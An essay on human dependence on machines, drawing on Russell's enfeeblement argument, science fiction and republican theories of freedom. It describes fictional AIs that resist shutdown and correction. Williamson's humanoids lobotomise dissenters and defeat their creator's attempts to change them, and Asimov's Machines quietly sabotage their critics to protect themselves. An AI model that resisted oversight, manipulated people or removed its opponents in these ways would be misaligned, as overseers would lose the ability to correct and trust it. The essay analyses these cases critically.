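# Human dependence on machines: scenarios from fiction, policy and evidence

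## What it means to depend on a machine

People depend on a machine, whether or not they realize it, when they could not stop using it without serious loss. The subject is older than computers. It includes novels about societies that live inside a single machine, engineers' worries about power cuts, and recent studies of doctors and programmers who work with artificial intelligence (AI). What people give up by depending on machines varies a great deal.

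Suppose a household that used to heat itself with an open fire installs central heating. The boiler takes over a skill, since nobody in the house now needs to know how to lay a fire, spot damp wood or keep a chimney drawing. The thermostat takes over a decision, because once someone has picked a temperature, it switches the heat on and off by itself. The boiler and the gas main together take over the supply of something people need to live, because an unheated house in a hard winter can kill the old and the very young.

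Some of these losses are much easier for the household to reverse than others. It can take back the decision by turning a dial, and relearning the skill might take a few weeks of practice. The supply can be harder to recover, because if a builder has bricked up the chimney, a resident who remembers how to lay a fire has nowhere to lay it. The household then needs a fallback, meaning a maintained and tested way of doing the task without the machine. A wood stove that somebody lights every winter counts as a fallback, but one stored unused in the garage probably doesn't.

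### Terms that are easy to confuse

Handing a task or a decision to a machine is delegation, and most delegation is harmless. Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output or actions when they are wrong. For example, people in a freezing room over-rely on a thermostat if it shows 20 degrees and they conclude that they feel cold because they are ill. This misplaced trust can occur without dependence, as when people believe faulty bathroom scales that they could easily do without. People can also depend on a machine without over-relying on it. A patient with kidney failure depends completely on a dialysis machine but may still check every reading. Teaching people to be more sceptical might correct over-reliance, but it would not reduce dependence.

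Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A grandmother who laid fires for thirty years and can't quite manage it any more has lost a skill. Her grandson, who grew up with radiators, never had it, which is a separate harm. She may recover the skill with practice, but he would need someone who still has it to teach him from the beginning.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term enfeeblement for a society losing the knowledge to run its own civilisation because machines do the work. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) estimates that the more than a hundred billion people who have ever lived spent roughly a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or about ten years each. Civilisation could not have continued otherwise, because knowledge in a book is of no use until someone learns it. Machines remove that constraint,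 since knowledge built into a machine can run a power station without anyone having to learn it. Russell thinks that once people have no practical reason to learn, they will find the loss of knowledge very hard to reverse, and would become "passengers in a cruise ship run by machines", on a cruise that never ends. The comparison comes from the animated film *WALL-E*.

Russell partly agrees that a well-designed machine would prevent this dependence. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he described a machine that sometimes refuses to tie its owner's shoelaces, as a parent eventually refuses a child. But people may not accept the refusal. Any one person may see little point in studying for years to acquire what machines already have. If everyone reasons that way, society loses its autonomy, the ability to form its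 own aims and to decide and act on them. Russell therefore looks for the remedy more in culture than in engineering. People would have to value ability over comfort, in a modern version of the Spartan ethos. He adds that they might need superintelligent machines to help bring this about, which seems to be another form of dependence.

This forecast is based on reasoning about incentives, without measurements. It depends most on the claim that learning will decline once it stops being useful. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell defends this claim by arguing that grades, accolades and Nobel prizes exist mostly because civilisation has needed competent people. Chess complicates his argument, because people kept learning it after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. But chess is fun, and it is hard to imagine many people studying sewage treatment for pleasure. The argument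 therefore seems weaker for enjoyable skills than for dull ones, which is not very reassuring because cities depend on dull skills.

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that the worse danger of enfeeblement is losing the capacity to care, not the loss of knowledge that Russell emphasizes. By this capacity Rousse means the skills of noticing that something matters, putting it into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and making and keeping promises with others. These skills need practice, and a machine that always preselects the best option takes away the occasions for it. Rousse offers no evidence that the capacity to care weakens with disuse, as mental arithmetic might, so this remains a conjecture. It does raise a possibility that Russell's account leaves out, which is that people could keep all their know-how and still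 stop caring who is in charge.

### Three questions to ask of any case

Two questions largely determine how to classify a case of dependence. The first is whether the machine has judgement, meaning that it chooses among courses of action in situations its makers did not spell out. In everyday speech, such a machine is "smart". A basic thermostat is not, since it only compares two temperatures and throws a switch. The second question is how well people could still do the task, or run things themselves, if they had to.

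All four combinations occur. In *WALL-E*, machines steer the ship and feed and entertain its passengers, who can barely walk. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Feeling of Power" (1958), people carry pocket computers that only calculate, and they have forgotten arithmetic. Hospitals can provide examples of the other two combinations. A radiologist may read scans with the help of an AI system but be able to read them without it, and a surgeon operates under electric light.

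| | People remain able | People have lost the ability, or never had it |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine with judgement** | A radiologist who reads scans with AI and could read them alone | The passengers in *WALL-E* |
| **Machine without judgement** | A surgeon who works under electric light | The people in "The Feeling of Power" |

The boundaries between the boxes in the table are not sharp. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), the Machine meets every need of the people who live inside it. Russell describes it as "intelligent infrastructure", but a reader could reasonably wonder how much judgement it has. People can also move gradually from one column to the other. A radiologist who leaves every scan to the machine for ten years may end up in the right-hand column without anyone having decided on it.

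The surgeon depends on the electricity grid in a way that the two questions above do not cover. By those questions, hers is the least worrying case, because she is skilled and the machine decides nothing. But if the mains and the backup generator both failed during an operation, she could not replace the supply herself, however much she had practised, and neither could any other user of the grid.

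So we need to ask a third question, which is how well the users could do the machine's job themselves. A capable machine does what its users could not do as well, even with practice. A convenient machine does what they could do, or relearn with modest effort, but prefer not to. The electricity grid is capable, while a pocket calculator is convenient for someone adding up a restaurant bill. Whether a machine exercises judgement does not determine which kind it is. Russell's shoelace-tying machine might be brilliant, but for tying shoelaces it is still only a convenience. Tests for hard cases come later. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. People can recover their arithmetic through practice, but a hospital needs a second source of electricity for power cuts, because its staff cannot replace the grid by practising their skills.

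We devised this ordering by three questions for this report. We found no source that sets it out under these names, and we will have to judge from the cases whether it is useful.

### Where the worry comes from

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, who applied Charles Darwin's new theory of evolution to machines. Butler traced all machines to a common ancestor, the lever, and suggested that human use determines which kinds survive, as natural selection does for animals. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. Butler predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected people to be comfortable, probably better off than in their "wild state", because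 the machines would still need humans to build, feed and repair them and so would have reason to be kind.

After describing this rather pleasant captivity, Butler called for the destruction of every machine. He anticipated the objection that this was impossible, and replied that the impossibility proves our servitude has already begun.

That is very nearly the definition of dependence given at the start, with the same test of whether people could stop. But Butler moves from "we cannot do without them" to "they are our masters", and the second claim does not follow. He writes in the same letter that if every animal in Britain except man died, and foreign trade ceased, the loss of human life would be fearful. The British of 1863 could not do without their livestock, then, but nobody thought the animals were their masters. Servitude would also require a power that could act against people's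 wishes. This is one reason to consider judgement separately from dependence.

Nine years later Butler returned to the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country. He recalled in a preface that the newspaper article was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel it has grown into "The Book of the Machines", a treatise that the narrator translates, and the argument has become more careful. The treatise's fictional author says that he fears no existing machine, but he is frightened by how fast machines are changing. He wants to destroy the more advanced ones while people still can, although he admits that they are harmless in themselves.

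The fictional writer of Butler's treatise has also given up on destroying every machine. He says that people would be extinct in six weeks without machines, and that even the human soul is "a machine-made thing", because machines have shaped how people think and feel. He therefore recommends destroying only as many machines as people can dispense with. This is a crude version of the line between capable and convenient machines, and it shows a difficulty with drawing one. If machines have shaped what people want and how they think, they have also partly determined what people can "dispense with".

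In a letter to Darwin dated 11 May 1872, Butler explained that he meant the chapter only to show how a writer can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion. It would be a mistake to cite him as a prophet, but his arguments are still worth weighing, and later writers made much the same ones seriously.

Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) popularised the hope that mechanical production would free people from the burden of labour. The online SF Encyclopedia's entry *Automation* describes modern utopian thought as largely a history of losing faith in that hope. It lists three fears that replaced it. One is that machines might destroy the world outright, and the other two concern dependence. People might become "automated" themselves through relying on machines, or they might be helpless if the machines ever broke down. The entry calls Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*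 (1926) a powerful picture of people enslaved and automated by machines, and Forster's story the most famous treatment of the breakdown.

Better engineering makes a breakdown less likely, because a breakdown is a problem of supply. But people can become automated even while everything works perfectly, because that is a matter of their skills and decisions. Better engineering may even make this worse, since people get little practice at doing without a machine that never fails. Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt's "The City of the Living Dead" (1930) combines both fears. Its people live entirely encased in silver wires that provide all their experience and meet all their needs. They have nothing left to do, and presumably they would not last long if the wires stopped working.

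According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Machines*, anxiety about people's alienation from their mechanical surroundings seems to have peaked in the 1950s. Writers remained suspicious of machines after that, but they came to accept that people could not part from them and began to explore how people would have to adapt to them physically and mentally.

Fritz Leiber's *The Silver Eggheads*, a 1959 magazine story that became a novel in 1962, treats dependence on machines as comedy. In it, authors are figureheads who operate prose-generating "Wordmills". They revolt and smash the mills, then discover that writing a book unaided is harder than they had supposed.

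## Machines that forbid people to take risks: Williamson's "With Folded Hands"

In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", people lose skills they still want to use because machines take away their tools, whereas Leiber's authors lost their craft because the Wordmills did the writing and nobody practised. The story appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, and Silverberg (1968) reprinted it in the anthology *Men and Machines*.

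Williamson's machines, called humanoids, are small, black and graceful. A single brain, the Central, controls them all from a distant planet named Wing IV. They follow one instruction, the Prime Directive: "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". An atomic scientist called Sledge wrote it after his discoveries had led to a war that killed nearly everyone on his planet. He wanted machines that no politician or general could use for war or crime, so he built the Central to resist every human attempt to change the instruction. He later found that he couldn't change it either.

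### How the humanoids take over a town

Underhill, the main character, sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. They are clumsy and can lay a table but can't cope with anything unexpected. Walking home one day, he finds a shop on a lot that was empty the week before. It offers free trials of humanoids. The next morning a humanoid calls at his office and asks him to sign over his property in exchange for its service.

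He refuses, and the humanoids don't force him. One of his salesmen quits the same day because his new humanoid has told him he no longer has to work. A customer returns an android that does everything the guarantee promised, because she has seen something better. The bank, where the humanoids have just made a large deposit, calls in his loans. When he gets home, his wife Aurora has accepted a free trial, and the humanoid serves the most elaborate dinner he can remember.

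Humanoids soon stand at the bank's windows and assist all the judges and lawyers, so the bankruptcy case against Underhill goes quickly. They also help the police, and when Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid stops him and explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings, but that people may continue driving until the service is complete.

People in Two Rivers therefore lose their work and property before they lose most of their freedoms. By the time they have a serious complaint, humanoids run the offices that might have heard it. The humanoids also change their terms. On the first evening, the one in Underhill's house says it can't leave unless Aurora asks it to, but when she later wants to be rid of them all, a humanoid assures her that they will serve everyone forever.

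### Skills lost by prohibition

The humanoids rebuild the house with doors that have no knobs, so Underhill has to call one to get into his own bathroom. People can't work the taps or open the windows either, because somebody might drown or jump. The humanoids remove the darts, the archery set and the tools in his workshop. When he bitterly suggests wooden blocks instead, a humanoid says that wood is dangerously hard and can splinter, and offers plastic ones.

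Aurora likes to cook a few special dishes, but the humanoids won't let her because stoves are hot and knives are sharp. They also take away her sewing needles, the use of the car, her novels, because they deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations, and her sweets, because the slightest excess weight shortens life. Her ten-year-old son Frank has to give up his football, skates and pocketknife. When he runs away, a humanoid brings him back to school. On the first planet the humanoids took over, Sledge had found that they banned most active sports and forbade science altogether, because laboratories can create dangers. People could still play cards or walk in the park while the humanoids watched.

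In his introduction to the anthology, Silverberg asks whether cars, telephones and elevators have "sapped our vigor". Like most worries about dependence, this one is about decline through disuse. Underhill still has his skill, but the humanoids won't let him use it. He trained as an engineer and enjoys working with his hands, and he makes precision parts on a small lathe after rescuing it from the pile of confiscated tools.

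Losing a skill through disuse and being forbidden to use it need different remedies. Someone who is out of practice needs to practice, whereas Underhill needs his lathe back. Russell's hope that people might learn to value ability over comfort would not help this family much, because they already do. But a long enough ban has the same result as disuse. Aurora would slowly forget how to cook, and children born after the ban would never learn.

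Underhill's daughter Gay gives up the violin even though the humanoids don't forbid it and are happy to teach her. She wanted to be a great musician, but she could never play as well as they do, however hard she tried. People kept playing chess after computers surpassed them, so her despair isn't inevitable, but Williamson may be right that some children would feel it.

### Why nobody can stop them

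Sledge first learned what he had done from a man who came to Wing IV to kill him. The humanoids overpowered the man and took him to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, the man was grinning in bed. He remembered his own name but not that he had ever wanted to kill anyone, and he kept whispering that he liked the humanoids. They told Sledge that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis to make them happy.

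After seeing how people lived under his machines, Sledge tried to rewrite the Prime Directive. He had built in an immunity for himself, an order that no humanoid should touch or interfere with him unless he asked. But the immunity ranked below the Prime Directive, so the humanoids ignored it and sent him into exile. He returned three times with weapons and never got close. He also published his science on several planets so that people could defend themselves. The humanoids always arrived before they could, because they reasoned that people with dangerous knowledge needed protection most.

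Sledge makes his last attempt in the apartment over Underhill's garage. The two men build a device to destroy the Central from more than a hundred light-years away by setting off nuclear fusion in the seas of Wing IV. Sledge believes it will work because the humanoids are efficient but not creative, so they won't suspect anything new. When he switches it on, the device fails, and the humanoids across the alley keep building a house.

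The humanoids had known about the project all along, because their senses had become keener than Sledge made them. They had shielded the Central, using what they learned from a screen that the would-be assassin had worn. They had let Sledge finish because they wanted the device. Their power plants run on heavy metals, which are in limited supply, and his fusion process gives them enough energy to serve people forever.

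When Sledge collapses, the danger to the Prime Directive is over, so his immunity applies again and the humanoid beside him may not help him. Lying on the floor, he gives up the immunity to get treatment. After surgery he remembers nothing of his past and says he is happy. Underhill claims to be happy too, so that the humanoids won't operate on him, and goes home with nothing left to do but fold his hands. The publisher Galaxy Press connects the title with an old gesture of obedience and submission.

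Underhill asks whether the device will kill the two conspirators, but neither of them asks what would happen to everyone else if the plan worked. The Central controls and powers every humanoid, so all of them would stop at once on every planet. People in Two Rivers would be stuck behind doors without knobs, beside taps they couldn't turn. They could probably break a window and start again, since they were running the town themselves until quite recently. On planets that the humanoids have run for decades, many adults would never have cooked a meal or driven a car. They depend on the humanoids completely, even for food, and cutting them off without a fallback might kill a great many of them.

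### Protection without a limit

The humanoids work correctly and without malice. The problem is that their instruction to guard people from harm doesn't specify how much harm to prevent, or what may be sacrificed to prevent it.

If sewing seriously injured one person in a million each year, a rule that tolerated small risks would let Aurora keep her needles, and so might a rule that weighed the risk against what sewing is worth to her. The Prime Directive has neither provision. Almost every human activity carries some risk, so a machine that tries to remove all risk, and can do the activities itself, will eventually ban nearly all of them.

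The humanoids can weigh one harm against another, since they may injure a person to prevent a greater injury to someone else. They also claim to serve happiness, which ought to count in favour of the needles, but they supply it more directly by operating on unhappy people. This removes unhappiness, the one signal that might have corrected them. Aurora's tears are good evidence that the service is harming her, but the humanoids would treat them as a symptom.

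The instruction also tells the humanoids to obey, and they do follow harmless orders, such as a request to call a doctor, but protection takes priority whenever the two conflict. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an online essay, points out that Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics contain the same basic ideas. The First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and the Second requires obedience only when it doesn't conflict with the First. A robot that read these laws as literally as the humanoids read their instruction would probably take away Aurora's needles too. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, reads the novelette as a second look at Asimov's kindly robots rather than a return to the older stories of monstrous ones.

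In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people fear that inventions built with the best intentions might end in disaster. He had also abandoned a story about an astronaut whose robot companion could survive conditions the astronaut couldn't. When he reread it, he noticed that people were inferior to machines in many ways, and wrote in his notes that the perfect machine would prove "perfectly destructive".

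Much later he recognised a more personal source. He had spent his first years on a remote mountain ranch, where his family tried to protect him from its many dangers. He felt frustrated and overprotected, but said he could not hate his family because he loved them. This may be why the humanoids are so hard to argue with. They resemble an anxious parent more than a tyrant, although a good parent also prepares the child to do without protection. Williamson did not want people to give up technology, and told McCaffery that any utopia without it was "simply wrongheaded".

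### The sequel and its disputed ending

Williamson returned to the humanoids in a 1948 serial in *Astounding*, which became the novel *The Humanoids* in 1949. It is set on another planet about ninety years after the first story, and its hero is a physicist, Clay Forester. When his wife complains of boredom, the humanoids give her a drug that leaves her contented and almost mindless. Forester joins a band of rebels with psychic powers and sets out to change the Prime Directive at its source.

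He fails because his new powers don't work for hateful or destructive purposes. In the novelette, the fault lies in the instruction, but Forester's discovery suggests that it may lie partly in him. The inventor of the humanoids, renamed Mansfield in the novel, is a kindly old man who explains why the machines are right. Forester still disagrees, so the humanoids alter his mind against his will. He wakes thirty years later, sees no reason to resist, and learns that a former fellow rebel is about to look for new planets where people and humanoids can settle.

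Readers who think the novel endorses the machines can point to the failure of Forester's powers and to Mansfield's arguments, since both come before the humanoids change Forester's mind. They can also point out that people in the novel have a future, while those in the novelette have only card games.

The opposing reading is that Forester's final contentment proves nothing, because the humanoids manufactured it. That seems right about his own testimony, since people's approval of a machine isn't evidence that it treats them well if the machine can make anyone approve of it. If Mansfield is Sledge under another name, his testimony is doubtful too, because the humanoids operated on Sledge's brain in the novelette.

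Williamson later said that he had meant the ending as a tragedy, told from the viewpoint of people whom the machines had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He admitted that it came out ambiguous and unsatisfactory. He said that some fifty newspapers reviewed the novel and that no two reviewers read the ending the same way. He tried an alternative in another sequel, *The Humanoid Touch* (1980). Although his intention is clear, sympathetic characters in the novel still make the case for the machines.

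### Which assumptions the scenario needs

A story can show which conditions would produce this result, though not that any of it is likely. Several of Williamson's conditions are unnecessary. The humanoids don't need to share one brain, because a million separate machines with the same instruction would take away the same needles. They also don't need to be better than people at everything. A fairly stupid machine could keep a workshop locked, although it would not have discouraged Gay from playing the violin. Brain surgery makes the system more secure and much more horrible, but people without tools or property would be stuck even if they could still object.

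It matters more that the instruction can't be changed. If Sledge could have rewritten the Prime Directive, he would have done so as soon as he saw the results, and the harm would have lasted only a few years. But he had a good reason for locking it, because the generals who wanted robots for their wars might also have been able to change it. Any lock strong enough to keep them out might keep him out too, unless someone could design a system in which changes required many people's agreement. Sledge, alone on his island with his machines, apparently never considered such a system.

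The lack of any appeal against the humanoids' decisions is just as important. Even with a fixed instruction, a human court with power over the humanoids could have ruled that eating sweets does not count as harm. Sledge's immunity comes closest to such a check, but it fails because the humanoids decide when it applies.

Rival machines might have helped, but only if they followed a different instruction. Underhill's androids can't compete with the humanoids, and a second company selling equally protective humanoids would have left Aurora just as restricted. If a less protective rival had been available, she could have sent her humanoid back while she still had a choice. The machines therefore need a monopoly to control a whole society, but perhaps not to control a single household. A frail person whose only carer is an overprotective machine could be in Aurora's position while the rest of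 the town went on as usual.

The story depends on the assumption that the humanoids protect people without limit. If they guarded people only against harm from others and let them take their own risks, they might still ban driving, since Underhill could have killed somebody when he ran the red light. But Aurora would get back her kitchen and her sweets, and Underhill his lathe.

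## Machines that govern well: Asimov, Banks and the objection that people would be pets

The humanoids make people miserable because their instruction to protect has no limit. Other writers have imagined machines that look after people more sensibly, and many readers would gladly live in those worlds. It is harder to say what people have lost if they are safe, comfortable and mostly left alone.

### Asimov's Machines and their small mistakes

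Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" appeared in *Astounding* in June 1950 and takes place in 2052. Four enormous computers called the Machines plan the world economy, one for each Region. Famine, unemployment and war have ended. People still run the farms, mines and factories, and a manager can ignore a Machine's instructions if he thinks he knows better. But nobody can check the Machines' reasoning. Mathematicians designed one artificial brain, used it to design a better one, and repeated the step about ten times, until they no longer understood the result.

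Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried about small errors. World Steel has produced twenty thousand tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule, the mercury mines at Almadén have fallen short since the spring, and a hydroponics plant at Tientsin is laying people off. The errors do little damage, but the Machines aren't supposed to make any, and Byerley fears that small imbalances could grow and lead back to war. When he asks a Machine about them, it replies that the matter admits of no explanation.

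Byerley visits all four Regions and finds that the trouble keeps occurring where people connected with the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines, hold important posts. He concludes that they are disobeying instructions on purpose, to discredit the Machines. He wants to outlaw the Society and bar its members from every responsible job, although he admits that this would take away some civil liberties.

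Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, tells him his theory can't be right. The Machines treat a manager's disobedience as one more fact about the economy, so if he ignores one instruction, they allow for that in the next. Disobedience therefore can't cause errors for long, and if errors persist, the Machines must intend them.

Calvin reasons that the Machines obey the First Law of Robotics, but because they deal with whole populations, the law forbids them to harm humanity rather than a single person. Humanity would suffer badly if anyone destroyed the Machines, so the law also requires them to protect themselves. They do this by arranging small failures that reduce their opponents' influence. The man in charge at Tientsin loses his plant and finds other work where he can do no harm, and nobody goes hungry. Calvin thinks the Machine refused to explain because people would be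 worse off for knowing.

According to Calvin, the Machines now decide humanity's future, and nobody else knows what it will be. It might be a world of cities or a return to farming. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its future, she answers that it never had one, because economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war had always decided what happened. He finds this horrible, but she suggests that it may be wonderful, since people will never have to fight another war.

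Calvin's answer is stronger than it first looks, because she compares the Machines with actual human history, in which people mostly had little control over where they were going. The Machines do very well by that comparison, and they treat their opponents more gently than Byerley would. But her theory is hard to disprove, because she can interpret any error as deliberate, and only the Machines could confirm it, which they won't do.

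The Machines also take posts away from the people who object to them, which is troubling because those people are the only group that might have corrected the Machines. The humanoids do much the same by operating on anyone who is unhappy. Asimov's managers keep their skills and could probably run a steelworks without advice, if less efficiently. But they have lost the power to decide, and Calvin warns Byerley that he will keep meeting obstacles if he moves against the Society.

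### Banks's Culture and the need to feel useful

The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks imagined a much happier arrangement in his novels about the Culture, a civilisation of some thirty trillion people spread thinly through the galaxy. Artificial intelligences called Minds run its starships and its Orbitals, vast inhabited rings that circle stars. Nobody is poor or has to work. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, says the Minds "govern the worlds" in which the Culture's citizens live.

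In his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) explained the reasoning behind this society. In Banks's history, the founders lived on ships and space habitats that broke away from states and companies. Living in space made them rely on one another and on their technology. Their AIs took part in the struggle to survive and kept cooperating with people after survival became easy.

Banks gives reasons why they would. Machines too simple to be conscious do all the drudgery, so the intelligent ones have no reason to feel exploited. Other AIs design each new AI to want to live, to understand things and to enjoy its own thinking. Banks argues that a mind like that would find a varied galaxy endlessly interesting and would think it boring to fill the universe with copies of itself. Looking after people presumably also takes a Mind very little effort.

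These are better reasons for leaving people alone than for looking after them. A boy who finds beetles fascinating may still keep them in a jar. Banks partly concedes this by allowing that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with us. He claims only that they might quite possibly agree to help, and that designing their software carefully could make this more likely. The novels therefore assume the Minds' kindness, though the assumption isn't absurd.

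In Banks's Culture, work is indistinguishable from play, and education continues until death. Some people help to supervise factories or repairs, and the Culture can adjust its machinery to need as much supervision as people want to provide. Banks thinks that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless, and that any stable utopia has to deal with both. Contact, the organisation that deals with other civilisations, tries to improve the less fortunate ones. Banks writes that its good works let the Culture's humans feel "vicariously useful".

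The word "vicariously" is a problem for the defence, because it means that most people get the feeling from work that somebody else does. Adjusting the amount of supervision to suit people's wish for it has the same weakness. If a factory would run just as well without its human supervisor, her work is a hobby, and she may suspect this. Williamson's Gay gave up the violin for roughly this reason. But many amateurs play the violin badly and enjoy it, and if a society taught people from childhood to value an activity for its own sake, very few might give up as Gay did.

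In the same essay, Banks defends planned economies but says those of the twentieth century lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of ordinary citizens. He says the Culture has gone beyond planning altogether. It holds votes in which people and machines count equally, but a machine usually carries out the result. So people participate continually, and perhaps intimately, but whether they participate decisively depends on what a Mind would do if it thought they had voted for something foolish.

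### Campbell's Machine, which leaves

John W. Campbell edited *Astounding* when it published both Williamson's story and Asimov's. He had already written about machines that look after people in "The Machine", which the magazine printed in February 1935 under his pen name, Don A. Stuart. Telltale Books' catalogue entry for *The Machine* lists it as the first of three linked stories. Lester del Rey, who introduced a later collection of Campbell's work, recalled that science-fiction readers of the time were all wishing for the day when machines would make everything easy.

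In the story, a Machine from another planet has fed and sheltered everyone on Earth for about 150 years. Most people spend their time playing games. A few practise old skills as hobbies, such as growing food in soil. One of them, Tal Mason, has built a 1940s aeroplane and refined the fuel for it, but the Machine forbids him to fly because of the danger. Then every air car and food dispenser stops, and the Machine announces that it is leaving.

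The Machine is leaving Earth because of its original instruction, not because it has broken down or anyone has rebelled. The people who built it, on a distant world, told it to make life better for them, and it took over all their work. Over many generations they forgot how to manage their own affairs and began to worship it as a god. The Machine decided that its help was making the race worse, even if each person was comfortable, and left so that they would have to learn again. It then came to Earth, saw the same decline begin, and is now leaving for the same reason.

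Like Asimov's Machines, Campbell's puts humanity ahead of individual people, but it lets a large part of the population die, while Asimov's only inconvenience a few executives. The Machine says, correctly, that the race will survive, and points out that the hobbyists know how to grow food. Most people fall into savagery and even cannibalism, but Mason and other self-taught people escape to an abandoned city in the north, repair its old technology and learn to feed and defend themselves.

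Such a catastrophe seems unnecessary. To get people to relearn farming, a machine could have closed the food dispensers one district at a time over thirty years, sending in teachers first. It could also have let Mason fly. The only fallback anyone has is the hobbyists, a few people who happened to enjoy growing vegetables.

Campbell also shows his own cure wearing off. A few generations later, the settlers' descendants drift south to a warmer country where food grows on the trees. They stop working and start to worship the memory of the Machine. This suggests that ease caused the decline, whether machines or fruit trees provided it, and that later generations don't retain a lesson learned through hardship. If so, a society that wanted to keep its skills would have to practise them in every generation, even when life was comfortable.

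### Minsky's pets and Pettit's idea of domination

People on Campbell's Earth had no say in whether the Machine stayed. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described a similar lack of control in a 1970 interview with *Life* magazine. He said that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

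Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the owners were kind. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, takes his argument from Philip Pettit, who revived an old republican idea of freedom. On this view, people are not free merely because nobody is stopping them. They are free only if nobody has the power to stop them at will. Pettit calls being subject to such a power domination, and he gives three conditions for it. One party dominates another to the extent that

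1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect some of the choices open to the other.

Pettit calls interference "arbitrary" when nothing forces the party that interferes to take account of what the affected people want, as they themselves see it. The interference need not be random or spiteful. Pettit gives the example of a rider who lets a horse go wherever it likes. The horse may wander all day without feeling the bit, but the rider can pull the reins at any moment, so the rider dominates it.

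Kindness doesn't change this, because it affects only how the owner uses power. A benevolent dictator may do nothing his subjects would object to, but they still depend on his staying benevolent. A democracy's laws interfere with people far more often than a lazy dictator would. Pettit doesn't count this as domination if citizens can challenge a law in public and get it changed. A ruler who has to answer challenges can't do whatever he likes. Sparrow adds that giving reasons isn't enough, and that citizens must be able to check a government that fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it.

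This last requirement rules out many arrangements that sound reassuring. Russell and others have proposed machines that find out what people want and then do it, leaving the decisions to people. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool in this way. But a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people in nearly every field, could ask everyone's opinion and then do something else. People could complain, and it might listen, but they couldn't stop it. Sparrow takes the premise that they couldn't stop it from the writers he is criticising, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect a superintelligence to outwit any attempt to limit its power.

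On Sparrow's account, a very clever machine wouldn't dominate people who could reliably switch it off or vote it out of office. He says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence is coming, and argues only that anyone who believes in the risk should think again about researching AI.

Byerley could use the same idea to answer Calvin, who says that people were always at the mercy of the weather and the economy. For Pettit, only an agent can dominate. A drought has no will, so it can't dominate the farmer it ruins, but a Machine that arranges his ruin because of his opinions is his master. It doesn't follow that people should prefer the drought. A hungry farmer might reasonably accept a master who fed him, and Sparrow doesn't deny that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become pets.

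Sparrow also borrows Pettit's eyeball test, which holds that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Pets work to please their owners, and Sparrow expects that people would pander to a superintelligence in the same way. They would also find it hard to plan while wondering how it might react.

Two scenarios from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) show that the eyeball test works only if people know who or what has power over them. In the "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some people alive and they feel caged, so they would fail the test. In the "protector god" scenario, the AI looks after people but hides so well that many doubt it exists. They feel in charge of their lives and would pass easily, although the AI could overrule them at any time.

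### Would a different arrangement avoid the problem?

Many people will reply that a power nobody uses does no harm. This reply relies on the older idea of negative liberty, which Isaiah Berlin described in a 1958 lecture. On this view, people are free as long as nobody prevents them from doing what they want, and the inhabitants of the Culture are freer than anyone alive today. Sparrow thinks the idea hides the effects of unequal power. He also suspects that it suits people who write about friendly AI, because technology fortunes fund many of them. His suspicion may be right, but it isn't an argument against negative liberty.

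He has a better argument in the case of an employee who watches what she says because her boss could make her life difficult on a whim, even if the boss never does. But a defender of negative liberty can accept this example, because the real chance of trouble changes how she behaves. If she knew for certain that the boss would never act, it is hard to say what she would lack, apart from a certain dignity. The two sides therefore disagree most about a machine whose good behaviour is guaranteed, and no such machine exists. Asimov's Machines fail by either standard, because they do take away people's jobs.

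In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but questions whether that must be bad. He points out that Sparrow's reasoning also applies to God. A perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him. If domination is always bad, we should hope that no such God exists. Some atheists do hope so, but Luck expects most readers to hesitate to agree.

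Luck then asks us to imagine that humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy every other civilisation in the galaxy. In one future, its AI can't act against human interests, and the plan succeeds. In the other, the AI stops it. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI in it dominates people. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while something could still stop us for the right reasons. He compares this with parents, who have to be able to overrule their children in order to care for them, although he grants that adults aren't children.

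The example is persuasive, but it shows less than Luck needs. The AI stops people from killing others, as any decent police force does, but it doesn't interfere with personal choices such as eating sweets. Readers can also easily approve of the AI's decision because the author has told them that the war is wrong. In real life people would disagree about that, and they would need a way to find out whether the machine had the right reasons or had made a mistake. Luck doesn't say how they could. He says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

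### A machine that can't want anything else

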